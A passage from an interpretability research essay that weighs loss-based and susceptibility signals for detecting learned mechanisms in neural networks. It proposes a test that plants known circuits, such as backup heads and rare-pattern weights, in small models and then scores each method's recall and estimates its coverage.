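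The network's error on colliding particles also revealed the change, so a well-chosen loss would have found everything the susceptibility found here. In their other experiment, the researchers trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate 16 × 16 grids in which occupied sites form a connected path from bottom to top. The parameter h was now the underlying probability that a site is occupied. The ordinary susceptibility mostly reflected how well the network had adjusted to different densities. The researchers then counted only the loss at critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to remain possible given the sites already generated. This version suggested that the network would learn about paths faster from sparse grids. They retrained the network on different mixtures of grids, and it did learn faster when the mixture had a larger share of sparse grids.

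A confirmed prediction is stronger evidence than two curves that move together. But in both experiments the general-purpose signal did not detect the ability, while a version designed with the ability in mind did. Hitchcock and colleagues say they expect practitioners to choose ψ to capture a known property. They add that trying many candidates takes little extra computation, because most of the computation goes into sampling the weights. That widens the search, although someone still has to specify the candidates. They tested two artificial systems and did not systematically study how the results depend on the sampler's settings.

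### A test with planted mechanisms

A better reference method would still not provide a complete list of mechanisms to check against. Attribution graphs, for example, trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) wrote in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that theirs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Every available list is partial and consists of mechanisms that were easy to find with some method.

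Planting mechanisms avoids this problem, because researchers know the mechanism is in the network and can check which signals detect it. Susceptibilities, for example, reflect the known structure of Elliott and Murfet's noisy Turing machines, which have two separate subroutines. A more conclusive test would be to plant several mechanisms of each kind that should be hard to detect, and score every signal on all of them. The theory and experiments so far suggest predictions for such a test.

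| Planted mechanism | How to confirm it is there | Per-token loss curves | Susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general circuit that replaces memorisation | Remove its key directions at each checkpoint | Flat on training examples, late fall on new ones | May shrink as the circuit takes over |
| A dormant backup head | Ablate it together with the primary head | Flat | Close to zero |
| A promoter and a suppressor that grow in step | Ablate each one alone | Flat wherever both act | Not zero, but with an unreliable sign |
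| A small late refinement | Ablate it and average over many tokens | A fall smaller than the noise | Unknown |
| Two opposed functions in one head | Ablate each function's own weights | Flat on tokens that need both | Can add up to zero |
| A rare pattern with its own weights | Supply the pattern | Visible if the evaluation text contains it | Close to zero |

Researchers can plant a mechanism by writing its weights by hand or by designing training data that make the network learn it. Writing the weights gives them complete control, but the weights may be unnaturally tidy. The scale of the weights alone can change a susceptibility, so a handmade circuit might be easier or harder to detect than a natural one. Training the network to learn the mechanism is more realistic, but researchers then have to find where it ended up. For a backup head, they could switch off the primary head at random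 during training, then check by joint ablation that another head had learned to replace it.

Each planted mechanism needs a control network with the same initial weights and ordinary data but no planted mechanism. Researchers should also make sham edits, such as rescaling a head's weights without changing its function, because a signal that responds to those would produce false alarms. The results of Ji and colleagues suggest three more controls. Researchers should test the Fisher trace alongside the LLC, because the two gave nearly identical rankings. They should check that a signal matches the planted mechanism's growth more closely than it matches another component's history. They should also report how far their sampler moved the weights.

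The scoring should test separately whether the signal is present and whether the search finds it. In the easier version, an analyst knows the relevant tokens and component and checks only whether the number differs from the twin's. In the harder version, which measures task-agnostic recall, the analyst knows nothing about the plant and runs the usual procedure on ordinary text. If a method passes the easier version but fails the harder one, as seems to happen with some patterns in the larger Pythia models, better clustering might help, but it cannot help a method that fails both.

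Twenty planted mechanisms of each kind would be enough for useful answers. If a signal missed all 20 planted backup heads, we could be 95 per cent confident that its recall on such heads was below 14 per cent. If it found 18 of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its recall would be about 68 to 99 per cent. Small models would do, so collecting this many samples should be practical.

The results would still not give a single figure for coverage in a real model. If π_k is the share of a model's mechanisms that are of kind k, and r_k is a method's recall on that kind, then

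coverage = Σ π_k · r_k.

A planting experiment measures r_k, the fraction of each kind of mechanism that a method finds, but not π_k, the share of a model's mechanisms that are of that kind. Suppose a method finds 90 per cent of ordinary mechanisms and 10 per cent of the hard kinds. Its coverage is 82 per cent if the hard kinds make up a tenth of the model's mechanisms, and 42 per cent if they make up six tenths. These shares would have to be estimated separately. Perhaps one could start with backup mechanisms, by ablating random sets of heads in a public model and counting how often other heads take over.
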